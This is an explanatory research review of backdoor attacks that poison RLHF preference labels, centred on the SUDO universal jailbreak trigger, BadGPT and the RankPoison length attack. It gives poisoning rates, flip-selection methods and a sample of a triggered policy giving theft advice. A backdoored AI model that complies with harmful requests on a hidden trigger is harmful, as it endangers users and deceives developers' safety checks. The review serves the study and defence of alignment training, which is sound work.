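# Backdoors planted through poisoned human preference labels in RLHF

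## How preference labels train a model and where an annotator can interfere

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices steers the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers use it to make models more helpful, to set their tone and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests.

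The annotators who compare a model's answers are often contractors or crowdworkers, and developers cannot easily check every choice they make. A dishonest annotator could deliberately choose the worse answer. If the mislabelled examples share a feature, such as an odd word in the prompt, the model may learn to misbehave when that feature appears and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call the corruption of training data *poisoning* and the hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. How much damage an annotator can do depends on how training turns choices into behaviour and which parts of the data the annotator can change.

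RLHF is now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer, replaces a human preference. Human preferences still matter most for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as style.

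### From example answers to a trained policy

Training begins with a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers for about 13,000 prompts.

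Developers then collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". To produce pairs faster, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Honest annotators often disagree, so a label that looks wrong to a colleague doesn't prove bad faith. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

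The pairs train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

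To fit the scores to the data, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the labels. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over that set, and $\phi$ the reward model's adjustable parameters. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum behind that average. If it trails by two points, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore widens the gap in favour of whichever answer carries the label "chosen". Nothing in the formula records who made the choice or why. A dishonest label enters with $y_w$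 and $y_l$ exchanged and pushes the gap the other way.

The last stage trains the *policy*, the language model that writes the answers. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and in this stage the reward model does the scoring that people did before. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

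The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from the training set, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could start producing strange text that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

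Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for this objective. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable. The penalty for drifting can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its weight at 0.001 for an early Anthropic assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the policy's score by less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that they could have dropped it.

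Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same reward model. For each prompt the policy writes $N$ answers, and developers keep the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_j}\; r_\phi(x, y_j), \qquad j = 1,\dots,N$$

In best-of-N training, developers sample several answers to each prompt and fine-tune the policy on the answer the reward model scores highest, using the same method as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can then repeat the cycle with the updated policy. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sampled 32 answers per prompt and ran three rounds.

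Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective above is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between them, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

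$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

That is the loss for one preference pair, and training minimises its average over all pairs. It has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the score $s_\theta$ is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the SFT model. A poisoned label therefore changes the policy's probabilities directly under DPO, whereas under PPO or best-of-N it can change the policy's behaviour only through the reward model's scores.

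### A harmless example of a backdoor

Suppose a garden centre trains an assistant on 10,000 preference pairs, and its annotators nearly always prefer plain prose to verse. One annotator wants the assistant to answer in rhyme whenever a customer mentions a blue teapot. In 200 of the pairs, the prompt contains the words "blue teapot" and the two answers differ in form, one in prose and one in rhyme. The annotator marks the rhyming answer as chosen.

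Each of those 200 swaps of chosen and rejected is a *label flip*, and the words "blue teapot" are the *trigger*. The annotator has corrupted 2% of the preference pairs, a share called the *poisoning rate*. If training works as the annotator hopes, the assistant will have a *backdoor* that makes it rhyme when the teapot appears. It will write ordinary prose otherwise, so routine testing will probably miss the backdoor. If the trigger instead makes the assistant comply with any harmful request, the backdoor is a *universal jailbreak backdoor*, the kind that worries researchers most.

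A poisoning rate is hard to interpret unless you know which dataset it refers to. In one experiment, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 corrupted preference pairs to about 349,000 clean ones, for a poisoning rate of 1%. They also added 2,000 of the corrupted answers to the much smaller SFT dataset, where the rate was 5.1%.

### Three powers an attacker might have

The example doesn't explain how the blue teapot got into the prompts. Experiments on preference poisoning assume attackers with quite different powers, so readers can easily mistake their results for findings about the same kind of attacker.

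Annotators have the least power when they only rank answers and other people supply both the prompts and the answers. An attacker who can only rank cannot insert a trigger into the prompts and has to use a feature that honest prompts already contain. The RankPoison attack in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) worked under this limit and used questions beginning with "How" as its trigger.

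An attacker who also writes the prompts can insert any trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed an annotator who writes a harmful request containing the trigger, receives two answers from the model and marks the more harmful one as better. The annotator cannot write the answers, so the attack depends on the model producing one harmful enough to reward. Rando and Tramèr simulated this on an existing dataset by appending the trigger to prompts and flipping the labels.

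The greatest of the three powers is adding whole preference pairs with answers the attacker supplies. In *Best-of-Venom*, attackers slip answers made for this purpose into a public dataset that developers may download, so that the model speaks well or badly of a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here, but it also works through the reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also distinguishes flipping labels in a dataset of fixed size from injecting new data. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot create the comparisons that would best serve the attack.

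Some annotators write prompts as well as rank replies. In Anthropic's project, the same crowdworker wrote the message and picked between the model's two replies. Anthropic even instructed workers on the harmlessness data to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful reply, which the developers then treated as the worse one. An attacker's prompts would therefore not have stood out for being harmful. Wang and colleagues' claim that annotators are "typically limited to adjusting preference rankings" is thus too general. So is the claim by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, that universal backdoors are less practical because the annotator must be able to add triggers to prompts. Their own backdoor tests add triggers in this way. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank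 the answers, and that Bai and colleagues did not explore this because a single annotator gave good results.

OpenAI's arrangement for InstructGPT was closer to what Wang and colleagues describe. Contractors ranked answers to prompts that came mostly from customers, though they also wrote some prompts themselves. At the policy stage, Bai and colleagues reused 137,000 prompts from their preference data, alongside 369,000 that a language model had written, while Ouyang and colleagues used only customers' prompts for InstructGPT. A trigger that a contractor wrote into a prompt could therefore have reached InstructGPT's reward model, but OpenAI would not have used that prompt again when training the policy with PPO.

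Every annotator can rank responses, and annotators on chat-style projects can often write the prompts too. Neither job includes adding finished preference pairs to the dataset. Only people who publish or contribute to a dataset can do that, so results that depend on it are weak evidence of what a crowdworker could do.

### Measuring success

To test a poisoned reward model, researchers take pairs with honest labels, add the trigger to the prompts and count how often the chosen answer still gets the higher score. A poisoned policy is harder to assess because it writes new answers that nobody has labelled, so researchers rely on one of two substitutes.

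One substitute is a *clean reward model*, which researchers train on uncorrupted pairs. Rando and Tramèr had each policy answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the clean model's scores for the two sets of answers. They deleted the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the difference. The other substitute is a judge, usually another language model, that labels each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered prompts on which the attacker succeeds. Judges also make mistakes. Baumgärtner and colleagues checked 480 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found 90.2% correct.

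Average reward scores and counts of harmful answers can give opposite results about safety. Wang and colleagues found that their attack, which aimed at longer answers, raised the average clean-reward score from 2.54 to 2.69, an apparent improvement in safety. But the share of answers that a separate moderation model flagged as harmful also rose, from 7.41% to 9.90%. An average can rise when many answers get slightly better and a few get much worse, while a count of harmful answers reflects only those few. A reward model may also reward qualities unrelated to harm; Lambert mentions length bias as a known difficulty of RLHF.

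Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the attack with a clean reward model and with GPT-4's harmfulness ratings on a scale of one to five. They describe the two measures as consistent, which is roughly right across the whole range of their results but not for small differences. When they flipped randomly selected labels and trained for four passes over the data, raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 5% of the preference pairs widened the clean-reward gap from 3.09 to 3.61, indicating a stronger attack, even though the GPT-4 rating fell from 3.48 to 2.93. They tested on only 200 prompts, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

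A clean reward model can also misjudge answers. Rando and Tramèr's smaller clean model agreed with the human label on only 73% of ordinary test pairs. It had also learned from most of the same pairs as the poisoned reward model, so the two may well overrate the same answers. Bai and colleagues gave a similar warning about reward models they had trained on separate halves of one dataset.

### BadGPT

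In *BadGPT* (April 2023), Shi, Liu and colleagues were the first to show that a backdoor could pass through a reward model into a policy. The policy, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small network. They poisoned 10% of the reward model's training data so that it scored the wrong verdict highly when the prompt contained a trigger, a short nonsense word. The attack succeeded on 97.23% of triggered examples in the reward model and, after reinforcement learning on prompts with the trigger, on 98.37% in the policy. Without the trigger, the policy classified 92.64% of reviews correctly, compared with 93.76% for a policy trained without the attack.

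The backdoor's effect carried over almost fully from the reward model to the policy, but the conditions were very favourable to the attacker. The task had two possible answers, and sentiment labels on reviews stood in for human preferences. The attacker was a dishonest model supplier with complete control over training, which is far more control than any of the three powers above gives. Later that year, Rando and Tramèr studied an attack by an annotator instead, using the trigger word SUDO and a policy that had to write whole replies.

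## The view that reinforcement learning blunts poisoned labels

The view that reinforcement learning protects a model against dishonest annotators rests mainly on one experiment, which Rando and Tramèr posted in November 2023 and published at ICLR in 2024. Flipping about 200 labels was enough to corrupt their reward model, but the policy kept behaving safely until they had flipped about ten times as many. They concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoning.

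Four months earlier, Casper and colleagues, including Rando, had described the idea of the attack in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They thought it was unclear how feasible it was.

### The SUDO experiment

Earlier backdoors in language models had narrow targets, such as making a model write negatively about a particular company. A universal jailbreak backdoor has to work even on topics that never came up in the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr's trigger, SUDO, is named after the command that gives a user administrator rights on many computers. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) have since extended the term "universal jailbreak backdoor" to backdoors that an attacker plants by editing a finished model, without poisoned labels.

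The attacker first needs a reward model that ranks answers normally on ordinary prompts and in reverse when the trigger is present:

$$r_\phi(x, y_{\text{safe}}) > r_\phi(x, y_{\text{harm}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_\phi(x+t,\, y_{\text{harm}}) > r_\phi(x+t,\, y_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $x+t$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger $t$ appended. The first condition keeps the attack hidden in routine tests. The attacker then hopes PPO will train the policy to write the kind of answer that scores well in each case.

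Hiring crowdworkers would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the dishonest annotator on the 42,537 training pairs in Anthropic's published "harmless-base" preference set. In most runs they picked the pairs to poison at random. Their poisoning rates are shares of that total.

Rando and Tramèr used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model family from Meta. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers from the harmlessness data, including the poisoned pairs, and from a helpfulness set of similar size. They then added an output layer to the fine-tuned models to make reward models, which they trained on the harmlessness pairs alone. Finally, PPO reused the prompts from those pairs, so SUDO appeared regularly during training, and the policy could earn a high score by answering harmfully when it did.

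The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each reward model scored the safer answer higher. Rando and Tramèr ran the test set of about 2,200 pairs twice, once unchanged and once with SUDO added to every prompt.

| Share of preference pairs poisoned | Label flips (approx.) | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
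| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

(The paper prints 0.05% in one place for the 212 pairs. This is a slip for 0.5%.)

An accuracy of 50% would mean that SUDO had made the scores no better than chance. Anything lower means that the harmful answer usually scores higher. A reward model that is right on 74% of ordinary pairs would fall to 26% if the trigger reversed all its rankings, so 26% is roughly the floor. With 212 flips, the 7B model's accuracy had already fallen about two-thirds of the way to that floor, and at a 5% poisoning rate it had nearly reached it. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, so a developer's usual checks would not have revealed the backdoor.

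The larger reward model was no safer than the smaller one. Six other triggers, from a single character to a long invented word, gave similar results. Accuracy understates the damage at higher poisoning rates because it counts narrow and wide errors equally. As Rando and Tramèr raised the rate, the harmful answer came to have its largest leads, when SUDO was present, on the pairs where the safe answer normally led by the most.

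### Why 212 flips were enough for the reward model

Flips that make up one two-hundredth of the data look too few to matter. The reward-model loss shows why they do. Take a prompt with a safe answer that scores 1 and a harmful answer that scores −1. The gap between them, $\Delta$, is 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the safe answer a probability of 0.88. In each training step a pair moves the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss at that point. For a correct label this pull is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ and widens the gap. For a flipped label it is $\sigma(\Delta)$ and narrows it:

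$$1-\sigma(2) = 0.12, \qquad \sigma(2) = 0.88, \qquad \frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{1-\sigma(\Delta)} = e^{\Delta} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

When the reward model scores the better response two points above the other, a flipped label changes the model about 7.4 times as much as a correct one, because training adjusts the model most for the labels it predicts worst. Typical gaps in the real experiment were probably smaller. Bai and colleagues found that the score gaps of their own reward models predicted annotators' choices fairly accurately. If the same held here, a model that is right about 74% of the time would have a typical gap of around one point, and a flipped label would have about 2.7 times the effect of a correct one.

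Neither figure would be enough by itself. If every pair in the set had a gap of two points and no trigger distinguished the flipped pairs, the 212 flips would exert a total pull of about 187. The 42,325 honest pairs would exert about 5,045 in the other direction, 27 times as much, so the attack would barely change the reward model.

The trigger keeps the honest labels from counteracting the poisoned ones. Honest annotators don't write SUDO at the end of their prompts, so every pair that contains it favours the harmful answer. The reward model can fit both sets of labels by learning that SUDO reverses the ranking.

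A flipped label's pull also weakens as the attack succeeds. It is 0.5 when the two answers tie and 0.12 once the harmful answer leads by two points. This fits the flattening in the table, where doubling the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% lowered the 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs by only one percentage point.

### What reached the policy

To save money, Rando and Tramèr used only 7B reward models for the policy tests and trained policies of both sizes against them. They judged the policies by the clean reward model's scores on the 224 test prompts.

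Without any poison, PPO raised the harmlessness scores well above those of the SFT models, and adding SUDO to a prompt made no difference. With one pass of PPO over the data, the universal backdoor appeared in the policy only when at least 5% of the preference pairs (about 2,100 label flips) were poisoned. It grew stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B policies became vulnerable at about the same rate.

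The 7B reward model was almost equally corrupt at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%, with accuracies of 30.4% and 28.2% on triggered pairs, but only the 5% rate produced a backdoored policy. When a prompt ending in SUDO asked how to steal from the clothing store where the user works, neither policy trained at 4% gave any help. At 5%, the 13B policy suggested putting the clothes on and walking out. A developer therefore cannot tell from a reward model's accuracy alone whether the policy will be safe. A higher rate also makes the reward model's errors larger and puts more triggered prompts into PPO, and either change might explain why the backdoor appeared at 5%.

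The 5% threshold is approximate. Rando and Tramèr tested only a few rates, and reinforcement learning is unstable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions that results often depend heavily on a run's random starting point. The policies also answered by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step. If the trigger made harmful replies more likely at a 4% poisoning rate, but still not the most likely, this test would have missed the effect.

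Even at a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor did not work consistently. The 7B policy refused one of the eight sample prompts that Rando and Tramèr print, about sedating an elderly relative, despite the trigger. They later poisoned 25% of the preference pairs to produce five reliably backdoored models for a public contest (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*).

A low score from the clean reward model also doesn't mean that the user got anything useful. At 10% the 13B policy answered six of the eight triggered samples with bare agreement, such as "Sure thing!" At the same rate, the 7B policy replied to all eight untriggered samples with only three dots. Such replies are harmless, so they don't lower the average score on untriggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr stress that this average held steady, which would make the attack hard to detect, but anyone who read a handful of these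 replies would have known that something was wrong. At 5% the untriggered replies were closer to those of the unpoisoned policies, which were themselves poor and often just "Sorry, what?"

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, one pass of PPO at a poisoning rate of 3% did not produce the backdoor. A second pass did, but the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. Training used about 2,550 triggered prompts over the two passes at 3%, compared with 2,130 in the single pass at 5%. They inferred that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts used in training the policy. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the rate, because the reward models also differed in accuracy on triggered pairs, with 38.2% for the one trained at 3% and 28.2% for the one trained at 5%.

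Rando and Tramèr also tested whether the policy was simply learning to avoid answering. They added the helpfulness data to both the reward model's training and PPO so that empty refusals would no longer be the best strategy, but the backdoor did not spread any better.

### A higher threshold and a broader backdoor

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a useful comparison because the poison does not pass through a reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models by SFT alone on data poisoned at 5% and 10%, the rates at which the attack on PPO had worked. These models directly imitated harmful answers to triggered prompts but, unlike the policies trained with PPO, did not become harmful on unseen prompts and topics when the trigger SUDO was present. Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to how reinforcement learning generalises from limited feedback, which also makes it good at teaching safe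 behaviour.

By their account, earlier researchers had backdoored instruction tuning, a form of SFT, with about 100 poisoned examples, but those backdoors affected only particular subjects or produced one kind of bad output. Although poisoning RLHF took thousands of flipped labels, it gave the attacker a trigger that worked on almost any subject. The result may reassure someone worried about narrow backdoors, but it also suggests that PPO can create a universal backdoor where SFT failed to.

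The summary on Rando's website goes further and states that RLHF can enable universal backdoors but SFT cannot. Tests at two poisoning rates and one model size are too little evidence for "cannot". The PPO policies also started from models that had already been through SFT on the poisoned data, which included harmful answers to triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they give no figures.

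Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove an earlier backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor that SFT had planted in a tool-using model succeeded 99.7% of the time both before and after a round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. SFT alone produced no universal backdoor in the SUDO experiments, so it can't explain the whole effect there. But it may have made the backdoor easier for PPO to instill, in which case an attacker who could corrupt only the preference labels would need to poison more than 5% of them.

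### The argument for inherent robustness

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and a 5% poisoning rate "likely impractical", a judgement that depends on how much of the data one annotator can supply. The best argument for their reading is that the attack failed at 4% even though the attacker could write prompts, faced no checks, had poison in the SFT data and got every triggered prompt reused in PPO. The reward model had learned the reversed ranking almost completely, so the attack failed between the reward model and the policy, not for lack of poison at the first stage.

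The structure of RLHF gives some reason to expect this. In SFT an attacker supplies the text that the model imitates, whereas in PPO the attacker doesn't control the answers and can influence their scores only indirectly. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a poisoned preference affects the policy less directly and less predictably than an attack on numerical rewards. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), which found that an attacker may have to add a large set of poisoned pairs to mislead training on a fixed preference dataset. Because that analysis covers attackers who add whole pairs, it supports the general claim but doesn't confirm the 5% figure.

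Rando and Tramèr suggest that a method that copes with noisy labels might cope with poisoned ones as well. Three well-known projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77% for their annotators. The reward-model results count against this explanation, because the reward model is the part that learns from the noisy labels, and 212 flipped labels corrupted it. Honest mistakes are scattered over all kinds of prompts and largely cancel out, while the attacker's flips all coincide with one word.

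A later experiment makes it harder to credit reinforcement learning itself with blunting poisoned labels. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor by poisoning about 2% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore gives no general protection once an attacker can arrange for harmful replies to earn reward.

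The other experiment found a gap between preference and behaviour in models trained without reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained by DPO on data in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to make them speak badly of AI whenever the subject arose. The models favoured the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they wrote such answers much less reliably on new prompts. Some of that difference may arise because the first measurement used pairs the models had trained on. Still, learning to rank a bad answer first seems to differ from learning to write one, under DPO as well as under PPO.

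### Conditions that helped and hindered the attack

Several features of the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice, most importantly the reuse of prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed that prompts from the preference data would appear again in PPO, citing Anthropic's project as a precedent. In that project, Bai and colleagues did reuse such prompts, but nearly three-quarters of their PPO prompts came from a language model. If 5% of the reused prompts had contained a trigger, the share in the whole PPO set would have been about 1.4%. Nobody tested the SUDO attack at that lower share, so it is unknown whether poisoning 5% of the preference pairs would still have been enough.

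The experiment also had no checks for dishonest labels. Anthropic's project was similar in this respect. Bai and colleagues spot-checked the quality of their crowdworkers' writing but did not filter out workers whose choices often differed from other people's.

Other features of the experiment made the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr used a fixed set of conversations, whereas a real annotator would see answers from the model under attack and could learn which prompts drew out its worst replies. The answers in their dataset came from Anthropic's much larger models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, so the reward models were trained on those answers but had to score text by LLaMA-2. Bai and colleagues had the same mismatch and found that training small policies was less stable, probably because their reward models had been trained almost entirely on text from the 52-billion-parameter models.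 Rando and Tramèr accept that the attack might behave differently in a live project that keeps collecting new comparisons.

During PPO, the policies tended to collapse into very short answers or endless repetition, so Rando and Tramèr adjusted the KL penalty and the length of training and added broken text to the reward model's data as rejected answers. Settings like these affect how far a policy moves from its starting point, and different choices might have raised or lowered the threshold. The 5% figure therefore applies to one training recipe. The finding that backdooring the policy needed far more poisoned data than backdooring the reward model is better supported, because the difference was about tenfold and held for both model sizes.

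Later papers often cite the experiment for the opposite conclusion. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) opens by stating that recent work, including the SUDO study, has shown RLHF to be "highly susceptible" to backdoor attacks. That is fair for the reward model but misleading for the policy at poisoning rates below 5%. The attack in *GREAT* uses DPO, and Baumann's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* applies the SUDO attack to DPO and three related methods, so neither result tests whether PPO blunts poisoned labels.

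### Random flips and selected flips

Most of the evidence for robustness comes from experiments in which Rando and Tramèr chose at random which labels to flip. They also tested two attackers who chose more deliberately. One poisoned the pairs whose answers differed most in harmfulness, according to a clean reward model. The other poisoned only conversations about murder.

They judged all three strategies about equally effective against the reward model, but their figures show more variation. With 0.5% of the preference pairs poisoned, random flips did the most damage, cutting accuracy on triggered pairs to 42.5%, against 49.1% for the most harmful pairs and 54.4% for the murder conversations. At 3%, random flips did the least damage, leaving accuracy at 38.2%, against 29.0% for the most harmful pairs and 30.2% for the murder conversations. By 5%, the three were within about a percentage point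 of one another. Choosing which pairs to poison thus seems to have helped only in the middle of the range, though some of this may be chance, since there was only one reward model at each setting.

Choosing which pairs to poison made a clearer difference to the policy. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 3% of the preference pairs, all from the most harmful conversations about murder, one pass of PPO was enough to plant a backdoor. It worked well on requests related to murder and spread only slightly to other harmful subjects. An attacker targeting a single subject would therefore have needed to flip about 1,300 labels, compared with about 2,100 for the universal backdoor.

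## The view that choosing which labels to flip makes the attack work

Some comparisons affect a reward model more than others. An attacker who can find the most influential ones should need to flip fewer labels, so experiments with random flips may understate the threat. Wang and colleagues based their RankPoison attack on this idea. They posted it in November 2023, the same month as the SUDO study, and published it in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

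### Why some flips count for more

Take a simplified reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer, such as its length or politeness. Its score is $r(x,y) = w\cdot\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $\Delta$ the gap between their scores. As in the SUDO calculation, an honest label pulls with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ and a flipped one pulls the other way with strength $\sigma(\Delta)$. Here both pulls act along $\Delta\psi$, so the difference between them is

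$$(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\Delta\psi - \big(-\sigma(\Delta)\,\Delta\psi\big) = \Delta\psi$$

Flipping a label shifts training by the difference between the two answers, whatever the reward model has learned so far, because the scores cancel out. Yang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a simple form of DPO and noted that something similar holds for linear reward models like this one.

Flipping the label on a pair of near-identical answers therefore achieves almost nothing. Flips on different pairs reinforce one another when the answers differ in the same way, and cancel out when they differ in opposite ways. An attacker who wants longer answers would look for pairs that differ a lot in length and little in anything else. Real reward models change their features as they train, so the formula is only a guide.

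### How RankPoison chooses

Wang and colleagues wanted the policy to write longer answers. AI companies usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost users more. Length also has little to do with safety, so they could test whether an attack can succeed while leaving the model's safety training intact.

RankPoison starts with the pairs in which the rejected answer is the longer one, because only those flips reward length. It then applies a quality filter. A reward model trained on clean data scores both answers, and the filter measures how much a flip would change the loss on that pair:

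$$\big|-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big| = |\Delta|$$

The result is the gap between the two scores. RankPoison keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, up to a quarter of the whole training set. The answers in these pairs are about equally safe, so flipping their labels teaches the reward model little about harm. From these pairs, RankPoison flips those with the largest difference in length.

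### Longer answers with less damage to safety

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 example answers. They trained the reward model on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, an open dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs, and ran PPO on prompts from the same dataset. The attacker flipped the labels on 5% of the pairs, or roughly 16,500.

RankPoison was compared with random flips drawn only from pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. The comparison therefore measures how much the quality filter and the ranking by length add, but not the benefit of choosing flips that favour length.

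| | No attack | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | n/a | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Test pairs on which the reward model scored the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |

RankPoison added about 22 tokens to the average answer, more than twice as many as random flips did. Two models with the same typical length would each write the longer answer about half the time, so the 57.1% for random flips is a weak effect and the 73.1% for RankPoison is a clear one. Random flips also nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, which a developer might notice. The extra text was often padding. Both the clean and the poisoned policy refused to explain how to make a bomb, but the clean policy used 46 tokens and the poisoned one used 127, mostly to repeat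 that making a bomb is illegal and dangerous.

The reward model went from favouring shorter answers to having almost no preference about length, yet the policy's answers grew by more than a third. In the SUDO experiment, by contrast, the reward model almost completely reversed its rankings at a 4% poisoning rate but did not corrupt the policy. It may be easier for PPO to add a sentence to a refusal than to turn a refusal into compliance.

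Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that RankPoison corrupts only the reward model and cannot directly influence PPO, the reinforcement learning stage, which they think makes the attack less effective. They also found that success against the reward model poorly predicted success against the policy. They trained reward models for one, two and three passes over the data. The one trained for a single pass favoured long answers most, but the policy trained against it wrote the shortest answers.

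The quality filter limits how much the attack lengthens answers. Without it, the average answer grew to 116.1 tokens and 82.4% of answers were longer than the clean model's, but the share of harmful answers rose to 16.7%. An attacker who wants the model to be harmful would have no reason to use the filter.
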